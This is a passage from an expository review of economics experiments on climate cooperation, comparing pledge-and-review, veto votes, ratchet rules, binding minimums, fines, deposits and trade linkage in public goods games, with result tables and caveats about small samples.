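Contributions rose most when the grades came last. They were 19 percent higher than without grades, which lowered the chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. Those chances correspond to group totals of about 58 and 69 chips. With only ten groups per treatment, the increase in contributions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.112). Grading before or between the contribution stages had no clear effect on contributions (*p* above 0.30).

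Players received the grade after the last contribution, so receiving it could not change what they gave. But they knew from the practice rounds that it was coming and may have wanted to avoid a bad one.

### From higher targets to higher contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg used regressions to trace how the review might have worked. They found that grading raised the targets, groups with higher targets pledged more, and players who saw higher pledges expected the others to give more. Players who pledged more, or expected more from the others, then contributed more. They found no direct effect of the grades on pledges or contributions.

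The estimated gain in contributions is smaller than the gain in proposals. When the grades came before or after the contributions, the average proposal was about 13 chips higher than without grades. According to the estimates, an increase of that size goes with 2.7 more chips in each player's pledge. Those higher pledges raise what each player expects of the others by 1.4 chips. Together, the higher pledge and expectation go with 1.9 more chips contributed by each player, or nearly ten by the group.

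Only the first link in this chain comes from a controlled comparison. The experimenters did not vary the targets, pledges or expectations separately, so the later links may again appear only because some groups had more generous players. The chain also does not explain why the timing mattered. Grading raised proposals equally whether it came before or after the contributions, but the median contribution was clearly higher only when grading came after.

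High pledges were common among groups that failed as well as among those that succeeded:

| | Groups giving at least 75 chips | Groups giving 51 to 74 chips | Groups giving 50 chips or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 11 | 22 | 6 |
| Average target | 93.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 |
| Total pledged | 91.4 | 84.6 | 74.5 |
| Average first-stage contribution per player | 12.6 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Average number of players giving five chips or fewer in the first stage | 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.66 |

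The least successful groups still pledged almost 75 chips, enough for an even chance of averting the catastrophe, but in the first stage they contributed less than half as much as the most successful groups. Barrett and Dannenberg report that conditional cooperators gave less in the second stage after seeing others give five chips or fewer in the first, and the grades did not prevent this.

### What earned a good grade

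When players could see only the pledges, each extra chip pledged improved a player's grade by 0.33 points. When they could also see the first contributions, each chip contributed improved the grade by 0.20 points, and the pledge no longer affected it.

Once all contributions were visible, a player who had pledged five chips more than another but given the same amount received a grade about 0.8 points worse. An early review thus rewards ambition, meaning how far a pledge goes beyond what the player would have done anyway, even if the player does not mean to keep it. A late review rewards compliance, meaning giving at least what one pledged, which a player can also improve by pledging less. But players in this experiment pledged more when they expected a late review.

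After the contributions, players gave themselves an average grade of 2.4, compared with 3.6 from others (lower is better). Those with the most flattering view of themselves did not behave differently afterwards.

### Pledges that others can reject

A review can also let players reject a set of pledges. The economist Bård Harstad modeled such negotiations in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018). Each party proposes its own contribution, and the pledges take effect only if everyone accepts them. If anyone refuses, the parties must start again after a costly delay.

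If all parties know how costly delay is to the others, one party can cut its pledge slightly without provoking a refusal, because the others would lose more by waiting. Every party has the same incentive, so pledges fall to what each would have done anyway. If the parties are unsure how patient the others are, each cut in a pledge raises the risk that somebody will refuse. Harstad's theory therefore predicts that uncertainty about patience raises pledges, whereas uncertainty about a catastrophe threshold lowers contributions.

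Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version with 310 students in Auckland. They played in pairs for 20 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Each player had 12 tokens and could give any even number of them, so that

income = 12 − own contribution + 0.75 × (total contribution of both).

Each token a player gave returned 0.75 tokens to each of the two players, so the giver lost 0.25. Each player earned 12 tokens if neither gave anything and 18 if both gave everything. The game had no catastrophe threshold.

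In one treatment, players contributed without pledging. In the other three, they made pledges and then voted on them. If both players accepted, the computer carried out the pledges. If either refused, nobody contributed and each player received a fallback payment, which stood in for the cost of delay in Harstad's model. The fallback was 12 tokens for everyone in one pledge treatment. In the other two pledge treatments, each player had an equal chance of a fallback of 6 or 18 tokens. Players learned both fallbacks before pledging in one of these treatments, and after pledging but before voting in the other.

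| | No vote | Fallback of 12 | Fallback of 6 or 18, known before pledging | Fallback of 6 or 18, unknown until after pledging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted pledge (contribution if no vote) | 0 | 0–2 | 2–5.5 | 12 |
| Average pledge | – | 7.6 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Pairs that accepted the pledges | – | 70% | 53% | 46% |
| Average contribution, counting rejected pledges as zero | 2.6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

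With a fallback of 12, the vote more than doubled contributions, a statistically significant increase. Contributions in this condition did not decline over the 20 rounds, while those without a vote fell sharply.

Average earnings were about 10 percent higher in all three treatments with a vote. Only the treatment with a fallback of 12 clearly links this gain to cooperation, because an unequal fallback can raise earnings even without cooperation. If nobody pledged anything, two players with a fallback of 18 would refuse and take 18 each, while two with a fallback of 6 would accept and keep their 12 tokens. In mixed pairs, the player with 18 would refuse, leaving the other with 6. Players would average 13.5 tokens, slightly more than the 13.3 they earned by contributing without a vote.

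### Which prediction failed

Harstad's theory predicts almost no cooperation when the fallback is 12. If one player pledges all 12 tokens and the other pledges 6, accepting yields 13.5 for the first player and 19.5 for the second. If the first player is selfish, they would still accept, since refusing yields only 12. Each player can therefore gain by pledging less than the other, until both pledge almost nothing.

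Real players were less forgiving. A generous player who refused this deal gave up 1.5 tokens but made the other player lose 7.5. About 6 percent of all votes punished a partner at the voter's own expense, which was enough to change which pledge was most profitable. With a fallback of 12, players who pledged 8 tokens earned the most, about 25 percent more than those who pledged nothing.

The opposite prediction also failed. In theory, players who did not know their fallbacks should have pledged everything. If a partner pledges all 12 tokens, a player who does the same earns 18. A player who pledges nothing earns 21 if the partner's fallback turns out to be 6. If the partner's fallback is 18, the partner refuses, and the player gets a fallback worth 12 on average. Pledging nothing therefore earns an average of only 16.5. In the experiment, however, players pledged about half their tokens, and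 their pledges fell over time.

Lippert and Tremewan think kindness weakened the threat. In this treatment, when a player with a fallback of 18 had a partner with a fallback of 6, 19 percent of the votes were to accept a deal that cost the voter money but helped the partner. Pledging everything was still the most profitable choice, as the theory predicted, but it earned only 10 percent more than pledging nothing, and most players did not do it. The experiment is only a partial test of Harstad's model, because players who refused received a payment instead of negotiating again.

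### Why a vote worked better than grades

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a bad grade may embarrass players who give little, but a player who has given expensive chips cannot recover them. In Lippert and Tremewan's game, nobody pays until both players have seen and accepted the pledges, so a conditional cooperator can pledge generously and refuse if the partner has not done the same.

The vote also makes pledges credible, because the computer carries out the pledges players accept. A player cannot pledge 12 tokens, win the partner's approval and then give nothing.

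Other experiments suggest that both features matter. In the game by Feige and co-authors described earlier, every player could veto a proposal but nobody had to follow an accepted one, and contributions did not rise. In an experiment by le Sage and van der Heijden, as described by Lippert and Tremewan, contributions went ahead whatever the vote, and players voted only on whether everyone could keep the money they had held back. The vote slowed the usual decline in contributions but did not raise them at the start.

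The 2016 and 2021 experiments also differ in group size, number of rounds and whether there was a catastrophe. Because several features changed at once, comparing the experiments cannot test any of these explanations separately. A veto may be harder to use in a larger group, where refusing a low pledge also punishes everyone who made a high one.

Still, the payoffs in Barrett and Dannenberg's game suggest that a veto could work there too. Suppose four players pledge all 20 chips, the fifth pledges nothing, and any refusal means that everyone keeps their chips and catastrophe is certain. If all five accept, the four can each expect to finish with €15 and the fifth with €30.50. If anyone refuses, all five finish with €14.50. Refusing would therefore cost each of the four €0.50 and the fifth €16. But the threat of refusal is useful only if something makes players keep the pledges they have accepted.

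### When pledges may only rise

Under the Paris Agreement, each country must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge should go further than the last. Economists call this ratcheting. It is meant to turn modest first pledges into ambitious later ones, but a country may start low if it expects a generous first pledge to raise its future obligations.

Gallier and Sturm tested this with 340 students in Magdeburg in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (2020), a working paper that appeared in a journal a year later. They applied the rule to actual contributions, so the game represents pledges that everyone keeps. Groups of four played five rounds, and each player received 100 units per round. Every unit contributed returned one unit to each of the four players. Each extra unit cost the player more than the last, and a player who had already given *g* units paid about 0.4 + 0.04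 × *g* for the next one.

A selfish player would stop at 15 units, where the next unit costs as much as it returns to the giver. The group does best if each player gives 90, where the next unit costs as much as it returns to all four. Gallier and Sturm therefore measured cooperation on a scale from 0 percent (15 units) to 100 percent (90 units). Each group played the five-round game five times:

| | No rule | Contributions may not fall | Contributions must rise |
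|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 49% | 11% | 10% |
| Cooperation in the last round | 29% | 32% | 30% |
| Average cooperation | 40% | 22% | 20% |
| Average group total over five rounds | 897 | 635 | 604 |

Both rules reversed the usual decline, but contributions started so low that the group total fell by about 30 percent. The difference in average cooperation is statistically significant for both rules.

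The rules should not affect purely selfish players much. They would give 15 units in every round when contributions may not fall, and would raise their contributions from 13 to 17 units when contributions must increase. The rules matter more to conditional cooperators, because they can no longer respond to free riders by giving less.

Suppose one player gives 90 units in the first round and the other three give 15 each in every round. That player earns 77 units in the first round, compared with 189.5 from also giving 15. Without a rule against lowering contributions, the player can drop to 15 in the second round and finish with 835 units after five rounds. With the rule, the player must keep giving 90 and finishes with 385. Compared with giving 15 throughout, the player loses five times as much with the rule as without it.

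Players seem to have foreseen this danger. In the first round of the first game, cooperation was already 57 percent without a rule and only 22 or 23 percent with one. Experience made players under the two rules more careful. Those who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated 7 to 9 percentage points less in the next than those who had not. Without a rule, the difference was less than one point and not significant.

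Companies may respond in the same way. Gallier and Sturm cite a study by Amano and Ohashi of a Japanese regulation under which new televisions had to match the most efficient model from an earlier year. Manufacturers held back the efficiency of their products so they could keep selling less efficient ones.

Two older experiments found the opposite. Dorsey (1992) and Kurzban and co-authors (2001) let players revise their pledges continuously during each round, and only the final pledge counted. Contributions were higher when pledges could only rise. Diev and Hichri (2008) obtained similar results in a public goods game with a threshold. In these games, a player could start with a small pledge, wait for others to match it and then add a little more. In Gallier and Sturm's game, players had to commit a whole round's contribution before seeing what the others did.

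### Adding a common minimum

If players start low because they fear that others will start lower, a common minimum might reassure them. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) had each player propose a minimum contribution for the whole group. The lowest proposal became the group's minimum for the first round, and after that nobody could reduce their contribution.

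Proposing a high minimum is safe when the minimum is binding, because a player who proposes 90 units will have to give 90 only if everyone else must too. If another player proposes 20, the minimum is 20. Selfish players therefore have no reason to propose less than the 90 units that would be best for the group. They also have no reason to follow a minimum that is not binding.

| | No rule | Contributions may not fall | The same, with a nonbinding minimum | The same, with a binding minimum |
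|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 39 | 37 | 18 | 22 |
| Average cooperation | 38% | 25% | 34% | 49% |
| Cooperation in the last of five games | 32% | 19% | 30% | 55% |

The binding minimum doubled cooperation compared with the rule alone. The nonbinding minimum did not raise cooperation significantly overall, although it seemed to help in the first game. In later games, some players gave less than the minimum, and others who had cooperated at first responded by giving less too. Something similar happens when players break pledges in games without a threshold.

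Alt and colleagues took 57 of the 76 groups in the first two columns from Gallier and Sturm's earlier experiment, so these results do not independently confirm that ratcheting does harm. The 19 new groups showed a similar pattern, but with so few groups the difference was not statistically significant.

### Smaller and more frequent steps

In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) tested whether players cooperate more when they can commit a little at a time. Online, 368 people in groups of four played an ordinary public goods game for five rounds. Each player received 100 units per round, and each unit contributed returned 0.5 to every member of the group. Players in some groups made one contribution decision per round, while those in other groups made five, seeing the results after each and adding to what they had given so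 far. In half of the groups, a player's total for a round could not be lower than in the previous round.

| | One decision, no rule | One decision, totals may not fall | Five decisions, no rule | Five decisions, totals may not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the first round | 46.4 | 20.9 | 67.8 | 47.1 |
| Contribution in the last round | 11.1 | 35.6 | 52.1 | 68.1 |
| Average contribution | 31.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 | 58.4 |

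Allowing five decisions nearly doubled average contributions, with or without the rule. The rule again made players start lower and finish higher, but this time the two effects almost cancelled out, so it had no significant effect on the average.

Gallier and colleagues used a computer simulation to find how cautiously players would have to start to cancel the rule's benefit. Half of their simulated players never contributed, and the other half were conditional cooperators. With one decision per round, the rule raised total contributions only if players started at more than about 41 percent of the level they would have chosen without it. The real players started at 45 percent, slightly above the break-even point.

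The experiment also suggests why the later increases are modest. With one decision per round and no rule against cuts, players who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by 17.2 units on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. Forbidding cuts prevents the larger response, but it also removes the players' main defence against free riders.

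According to Gallier and colleagues, frequent decisions help because players can build trust while risking little at each step. A player who gives 10 units and gets nothing in return can stop and keep the other 90. But these players may also have given more because they had five chances to give instead of one. Without the rule, they gave an average of 17.7 units in the first decision of a round and 7.7 in the fifth. Someone who gave 17.7 percent of their remaining money each time would give 8.1 units in the fifth decision and 62 in total, very close to what happened.

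The treatment with five decisions also had a ratchet, because players could add to their contribution during a round but could not take anything back. This may reconcile the result with the older experiments in which pledges could only rise, since players in both could move up in small steps and see how others responded before going further. A ratchet may therefore cause problems mainly when it makes players commit a large amount at once. Meeting more often would not by itself solve this problem if countries had to commit just as much each time.

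Five rounds may be too few to judge such a rule. With one decision per round, groups under the rule were giving three times as much as the others by the end. One more round at those levels would have made their total contributions higher than the other groups'. But in a longer game, players might start even lower, because the rule would bind them for longer and make a generous start riskier.

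## Do penalties and binding commitments work better than pledges?

Penalties and binding commitments raise contributions more than pledges do if players cannot easily avoid them. In the most direct comparison, fines for breaking a pledge made players keep their word more often, but groups behaved much as they did without any agreement. Players could avoid the fines by promising little or by staying out of the agreement. Designs that prevent this have worked much better. These results come mostly from groups of four or five, and none come from games with an uncertain threshold.

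### Fines for broken pledges

Del Ponte and colleagues compared pledges, fines and peer evaluation in one experiment with 371 participants from the National University of Singapore, who played online in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, a player chose an output between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 tokens per unit. But output also put everyone at risk. If the group produced *Q* units in total, each player faced a disaster with probability

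risk = (*Q*/100)², or 100 percent if *Q* was above 100.

A player hit by a disaster earned nothing in that round. The computer made a separate draw for each player, so a disaster could hit one player and not the other two. Holding back output is equivalent to contributing in the other games, because it costs the player income and protects the whole group.

A player who produces *q* units can expect to earn

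12 × *q* × (1 − *Q*²/10,000).

One more unit brings in 12 tokens if no disaster occurs, but it also raises the risk of losing the income from all the other units. A selfish player keeps adding units until the two effects balance:

1 − *Q*²/10,000 = 2 × *q* × *Q*/10,000.

If all three players do this, *Q* is 3*q* and the condition becomes 15*q*² = 10,000. Each player then produces 25.8 units, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. A group deciding together would also count the danger to the other two players, which triples the right-hand side. The condition becomes 27*q*² = 10,000, so each player produces 19.2 units and the risk is 33 percent. Each player can then expect 154 tokens per round, compared with 124 in the Nash equilibrium.

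Cheating is profitable, as in other social dilemmas. If two players produce 19.2 units each, the third does best by producing about 33.5, for an expected 194 tokens. The two cooperators then get 111 each, less than they would earn if nobody cooperated.

Every group played the first three rounds without an agreement, and groups in two of the six treatments never had the chance to make one. In the other four treatments, players could make a new agreement every three rounds:

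1. Each player pledged a maximum output.
2. The group voted on the pledges. If a majority rejected them, the players revised their pledges and voted again, up to three times.
3. If a majority accepted, each player decided whether to join the agreement.

In two of these treatments, members paid a fine of 8 tokens for every unit they produced above their pledge, and all members shared the proceeds equally. With three members, a player got back a third of their own fine, so each extra unit cost a net 5.33 tokens. A player gains the same amount from an extra unit when everyone produces 19.2 units. The fine could therefore hold output at the group's best level, but only if all three players joined and pledged no more than 19.2 units.

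Half the treatments also included peer evaluation. After each round, a player could take up to three reputation points from one group member and give them to the other. At the end, the experimenters had a tree planted in the name of the player with the most points.

| Treatment | Average output | Risk of disaster | Players who joined | Average pledge | Pledges below the player's earlier output | Choices that kept the pledge |
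|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | 51% | – | – | – | – |
| Evaluation only | 23.2 | 50% | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 52% | 85% | 25.4 | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and evaluation | 23.5 | 51% | 89% | 25.7 | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 53% | 80% | 26.3 | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and evaluation | 23.6 | 53% | 67% | 26.0 | 13% | 96% |

Fines raised compliance from about 90 to 98 percent, and the increase was still statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.045). But output rose over time in every treatment and did not differ significantly between any two of them (all *p* > 0.46).

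This is because players pledged, on average, to stay below 25 or 26 units, which was more than they produced without an agreement. At most a third of pledges were below the player's own output in the first three rounds, so most players could keep their promises without reducing their output.

Staying out was also attractive, because if two members pledge 19.2 units and keep to it, the outsider can produce 33.5 and pay no fine. Joining with an ambitious pledge is therefore risky for anyone who expects another player to stay out. Fines seemed to reduce participation from 89 to 67 percent when players also evaluated one another, but the drop was not significant after the correction (*p* = 0.13).

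Peer evaluation did not help either. Players took reputation points from those who produced more, but they did not reward ambitious pledges. In the treatment with evaluation and no fines, players with easy pledges received more points. Losing points did not lead players to produce less later, once the researchers accounted for their earlier output.

The experiment gave players only a modest reason to organise. Without an agreement they produced 23.5 units, already below the selfish prediction. At that level, the formula gives earnings of about 142 tokens per player, so full cooperation would raise earnings by less than 9 percent. Players might make more ambitious pledges if they had more to gain from them.

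### Deposits

A country or player can avoid a fine by refusing to pay it or by staying out of the agreement. Del Ponte and colleagues modeled their fines on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, under which countries could postpone penalties indefinitely or withdraw. McEvoy (2025), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that a penalty for sovereign states must be large enough to deter them and credible, meaning that someone will impose it. A deposit makes the penalty more credible because members pay it before they can break their promise.

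In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested refundable deposits in a public goods game. Players first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the agreement took effect, and members who contributed as agreed got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone who had paid got an immediate refund and the group played an ordinary public goods game.

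When every player had to join, groups with deposits earned nearly the maximum possible. Deposits were far less effective when only some players had to join, and sometimes disrupted cooperation.

The standard four-player game, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token, helps explain this result. Suppose members agree to give all 20 tokens. A member who then gives nothing gains 12 tokens, so any deposit above 12 is enough to deter cheating.

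If all four players must join, the agreement fails when anyone refuses. Selfish players then earn 20 tokens each instead of 32, so refusing is a mistake. If three members are enough and one player stays out, the members earn 24 each and the outsider earns 44. Each player would still rather be a member than have no agreement, but would most like the other three to join without them. If two players stay out, each expecting the others to join, the agreement fails.

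McEvoy (2008) found a similar contrast when members could break their commitments and had to pay for the enforcement needed to prevent it. This lowered the total contributed. Many members did not comply, and an agreement needed more members to be worth joining. Average contributions rose significantly when the rules required everyone to join, but under such a rule a single refusal can block the agreement.

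In a later experiment, reported in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) made the benefits of the public good uncertain, and deposits remained highly effective. Even deposits too small to deter a selfish player helped, and they suggest that paying a deposit helps players coordinate. Like an early contribution, a deposit may reassure other players more than a free pledge because it puts money at risk.

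Fines can also work without deposits if players cannot opt out of them. Del Ponte and colleagues review several experiments in which a group voted on an automatic fine for anyone who did not contribute everything. If the vote passed, the rule applied to every member. In one, Tyran and Feld (2006) found that contributions rose significantly when the fine was large enough to deter a selfish player. Results with smaller fines are mixed. Neither Tyran and Feld nor Vollan and co-authors (2017) found a significant effect, but Gallier (2020) found a significant increase.

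*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports another experiment, in which players decided separately whether to join and whether to comply. Enforcing compliance improved it significantly only when participation was also enforced. Del Ponte and colleagues found that fines improved compliance even though players could stay out, but those who joined had mostly promised to do what they were already doing.

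### Agreements that bind their members

Some experiments remove the option to cheat. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players could set up an institution that made its members contribute, while outsiders could give whatever they liked. Theory predicts that selfish players may form such institutions, including ones that cover only part of the group. The players did form them, and having the option raised both contributions and group earnings, but success was not guaranteed.

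Institutions are much harder to form in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) increased the group size from four players to eight or twelve and found that institutions almost never formed. This seriously limits the earlier result, since eight is still a small number of parties for an international agreement.

One possible reason is that a larger group offers more chances to free ride. In the standard game with a return of 0.4, three members who give everything earn 24 tokens each, more than the 20 they would earn without an agreement, however many outsiders there are. In a group of four, only one player can free ride on the three members, but in a group of twelve, nine can. Each player in the larger group therefore has more reason to hope that others will form the institution.

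Ambitious terms can also discourage players from joining a coalition. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reports that few players joined when the rules required members to do whatever was best for all members together. Binding rules make members comply, but each player must still decide that joining is worthwhile.

### One commitment for everyone

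Enforcement may work better if players negotiate a single commitment that applies to them all. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested this in Munich with groups of four. In the main experiment, players differed in how much money they had, how much they gained from the public good and how much of it they wanted. They first chose whether to take part in a negotiation, then had three minutes to exchange proposals on screen. There were three types of negotiation:

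- **Individual commitments:** each player chose his or her own contribution, as countries do under the Paris Agreement.
- **A tailored schedule:** players had to agree unanimously on a list that gave a separate contribution for each of them, similar to what negotiators attempted for Kyoto.
- **A uniform minimum:** each player proposed a minimum contribution for everyone taking part, and the lowest proposal applied to all of them.

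In some treatments the computer enforced players' commitments, while in others players could break them without penalty. Players who stayed out of the negotiation could always contribute what they liked. The table gives commitments and contributions as a percentage of the level that was best for the group, averaged over all players, including those who stayed out.

| | Individual commitments | Tailored schedule | Uniform minimum |
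|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforced** | | | |
| Players who took part | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Average contribution | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Not enforced** | | | |
| Players who took part | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Average commitment | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Average contribution | 34% | 34% | 52% |

The uniform minimum led to the highest contributions with or without enforcement. Players gave more under an unenforced uniform minimum than under enforced individual commitments. Enforcement raised contributions by 31 percentage points under the uniform minimum, 14 under the tailored schedule and 11 under individual commitments.

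Enforcing individual commitments seems mainly to have made players more cautious about what they promised. They committed to 65 percent of the best level when they could break their word, but only 40 percent when they could not. They gave somewhat more with enforcement than without it, but far less than they had promised when they were free to break their word. As with the fines in Singapore, compliance improved but players promised less.

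Like Alt and colleagues' binding minimum, a uniform minimum avoids this problem because it makes a high proposal safe. It worked here even though the players differed. Schmidt and Ockenfels' theory predicts that the group will reach its best outcome if at least three of the four players take part. When all four did, they committed to 96 percent of the best level.

The tailored schedule failed mainly because players could not agree on it. Only 43 percent of these negotiations produced an agreement, but those agreements set contributions at 87 percent of the best level on average. In a separate experiment with enforcement and identical players, where equal shares were an obvious solution, players gave 58 percent with a schedule and 57 percent with a uniform minimum, compared with 41 percent under individual commitments. The advantage of a uniform minimum over a schedule therefore depends on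 players differing enough to disagree about fair shares.

Schmidt and Ockenfels had no treatment in which players contributed without negotiating. Their results show that a uniform minimum works better than individual commitments, but not how much either improves on having no commitments.

The rule also gives the least willing participant a great deal of power, because if even one of four players proposes nothing, the minimum is zero. Among nearly 200 countries, some would almost certainly propose very little. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore favor starting with a "climate club" of major economies, an idea they take from the economist William Nordhaus. The club could later draw in other countries by offering financial help or taxing their exports.

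### Linking the public good to trade

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested whether the threat of tariffs can make such a club work. Their premise is that free trade is easier to sustain than a global public good because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so each can respond directly to the other's tariffs. A country that stops cutting emissions harms every country a little, and the others cannot exclude it from the benefits of a stable climate.

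In their game, each of five players handed in either a red card, which paid 2 tokens to every player, or a black card, which paid 5 tokens only to the player who handed it in. Red was the cooperative choice, but black earned a player 3 more tokens, whatever the others did. Each player also earned *b* tokens from trading freely with each of the other four.

When trade and the public good were separate, everyone received the full gains from trade. When they were linked, players traded freely only with those who handed in the same color. This represents members of an agreement imposing tariffs on outsiders, who retaliate. If *k* of the other four players hand in red cards, the linked game pays

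income from red = 2 × (*k* + 1) + *b* × *k*

income from black = 5 + 2 × *k* + *b* × (4 − *k*).

Red pays better when *k*, the number of other players who choose red, is greater than 2 + 3/(2*b*). In half of the main treatments *b* was 3, so red paid better if at least three others chose it. In the other half *b* was 1, and red paid better only if all four others chose it. If *b* were 0.75 or less, red would never pay better, so the game would remain a prisoners' dilemma and linking would be useless.

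For larger values of *b*, linking creates a coordination game in which everyone playing red and everyone playing black are both equilibria. Black is the safer choice because red is profitable only when more than half of the others choose it. Nordhaus's version of the club is easier to sustain because he assumes that outsiders agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt this promise would be credible, since an outsider facing tariffs does better by imposing its own.

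A failed attempt can leave everyone worse off. Suppose *b* is 1 and three players choose red while two choose black. If trade is separate, each red player earns 10 tokens and each black player earns 15. If trade is linked, they earn 8 and 12, because the two sides no longer trade freely with each other.

Each group played five rounds with the issues separate, then voted on whether to link them before each of four further blocks of five rounds. Under the "unilateral" rule, a single vote linked the issues, and everyone could then play either card. Under the "multilateral" rule, linking required three of five votes when *b* was 3 and four of five when *b* was 1. If the vote passed, everyone who had voted to link had to play red. Each of the four treatments had 20 groups. In the last four rows, the averages after the first block combine the published figures for linked and unlinked groups.

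| | *b* = 3, unilateral | *b* = 3, multilateral | *b* = 1, unilateral | *b* = 1, multilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that linked after the first vote | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Groups that linked after the last vote | 80% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Red cards in the first block, before any vote | 40% | 44% | 46% | 40% |
| Red cards in the last block | 79% | 96% | 59% | 81% |
| Average earnings in the first block | 19.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
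| Average earnings after the first vote | 18.9 | 20.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Average earnings in the last block | 20.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

Linking raised contributions most when those who voted for it had to follow through. Groups were slower to link under the multilateral rule, but almost all the players in linked groups then contributed. Under the unilateral rule, groups linked sooner and often failed to coordinate. With low gains from trade, every group linked after the first vote, and average earnings fell from 11.3 to 10.8 tokens even though contributions rose.

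Groups rarely recovered from such a failure. In 15 of 18 cases, they either linked the issues again and failed again or went back to keeping them separate. By contrast, groups that voted against linking under the multilateral rule often linked the issues successfully later.

The multilateral rule's advantage seems to come from the commitment to play red rather than from the vote. In two additional treatments, linking needed a majority but its supporters could still play black, and these groups did no better than those under the unilateral rule. The multilateral rule's advantage was significant when gains from trade were low but not when they were high.

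The experiment probably understates the danger of linking. Players were certain to keep the full gains from trade if they kept trade separate, and nobody could start a wider trade war. All five players were also identical, so none could do more damage with tariffs than the others, as a large economy could.

Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol as a real agreement with a similar design. The treaty took effect only after enough countries had joined, and its members banned trade with non-members in CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The ban then gave the remaining countries a reason to join.

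### Punishment by other players

Players can also punish free riders themselves. Fehr and Gächter found that contributions rise when players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Del Ponte and colleagues object that the equivalent for governments, trade sanctions against countries that miss their emissions targets, is difficult to impose. Sanctions also cost the country that imposes them, so each government would prefer that others impose them.

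*Paying to Punish on a free ride* (McEvoy, 2025) reports an experiment in which both members of a voluntary coalition and players who had stayed out could pay to punish. Outsiders were as likely as members to punish a member who broke the agreement, even though the outsiders were free riding themselves.

### What changes when the threshold is uncertain?

None of these experiments tested penalties or binding commitments in a game with an explicitly uncertain threshold. Cherry and McEvoy's 2017 experiment had uncertain benefits, but most of the others had no catastrophe.

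Del Ponte and colleagues' game comes closest to testing fines under an uncertain threshold. Each player's chance of disaster was (*Q*/100)², where *Q* was the group's total output. A hidden limit between 0 and 100 units could produce the same odds, with disaster striking whenever total output exceeded it. But the instructions described a rising risk instead of a hidden limit, and the outcome was drawn separately for each player. The failure of fines in this game is therefore only indirect evidence about uncertain thresholds.

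In theory, stronger commitments could solve the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 chip game with a threshold range of 100 to 200 chips. A player gains €0.80 by keeping one expensive chip and €8 by keeping all ten, so a fine above €0.80 per missing chip or a deposit above €8 would make it worthwhile to honor a pledge to contribute 20 chips. A binding uniform minimum would also work, because all ten players would want it set at 20 chips.

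Getting everyone to join would still be the main difficulty. If nine players bind themselves to give 20 chips, the tenth still gains the €8 by staying out. When the threshold is known, an outsider loses by giving less than an equal share. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes it more important to require everyone to join, which is harder with ten players than with four.

The table compares the designs. A dash means that the study's published summary gives no comparable figure.

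| Design | Participation | Ambition | Compliance | Outcome | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges without fines (Del Ponte and colleagues) | 85% joined | 33% of pledges below earlier output | 90% | No change in output | Rising risk of disaster |
| Pledges with fines (Del Ponte and colleagues) | 80% joined | 19% of pledges below earlier output | 98% | No change in output | Rising risk of disaster |
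| Deposits (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) | Best when everyone must join | – | – | Nearly full efficiency if everyone must join, much less otherwise | None reported |
| Binding institutions (Kosfeld and colleagues) | Voluntary, and may cover part of the group | – | Enforced for members | Higher contributions and earnings, but not in every group | None reported |
| Enforced individual commitments (Schmidt and Ockenfels) | 83% took part | 40% of the best level | Enforced | Contributions at 45% of the best level | None |
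| Enforced uniform minimum (Schmidt and Ockenfels) | 82% took part | 73% of the best level | Enforced | Contributions at 83% of the best level | None |
| Trade linkage, unilateral (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) | 75–80% of groups linked at the end | Fixed: play red | Voluntary | 59–79% of cards red at the end, with early losses when gains from trade were low | None |
| Trade linkage, multilateral (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) | 75–95% of groups linked at the end | Fixed: play red | Enforced for those who voted to link | 81–96% of cards red at the end | None |

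## How far do student experiments tell us about states and companies?

The largest effects in these experiments are too big to be accidents of small samples, but the games leave out much of what governments and companies face. The record of the Paris Agreement broadly resembles the laboratory results, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because players also break their pledges in games without a threshold.

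### What ten groups can detect

Many of these experiments had about ten groups per treatment, so they could easily miss a moderate effect. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment finds a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. When they compare the averages of two treatments with *n* groups each, the smallest difference that gives them 80 percent power is about

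(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

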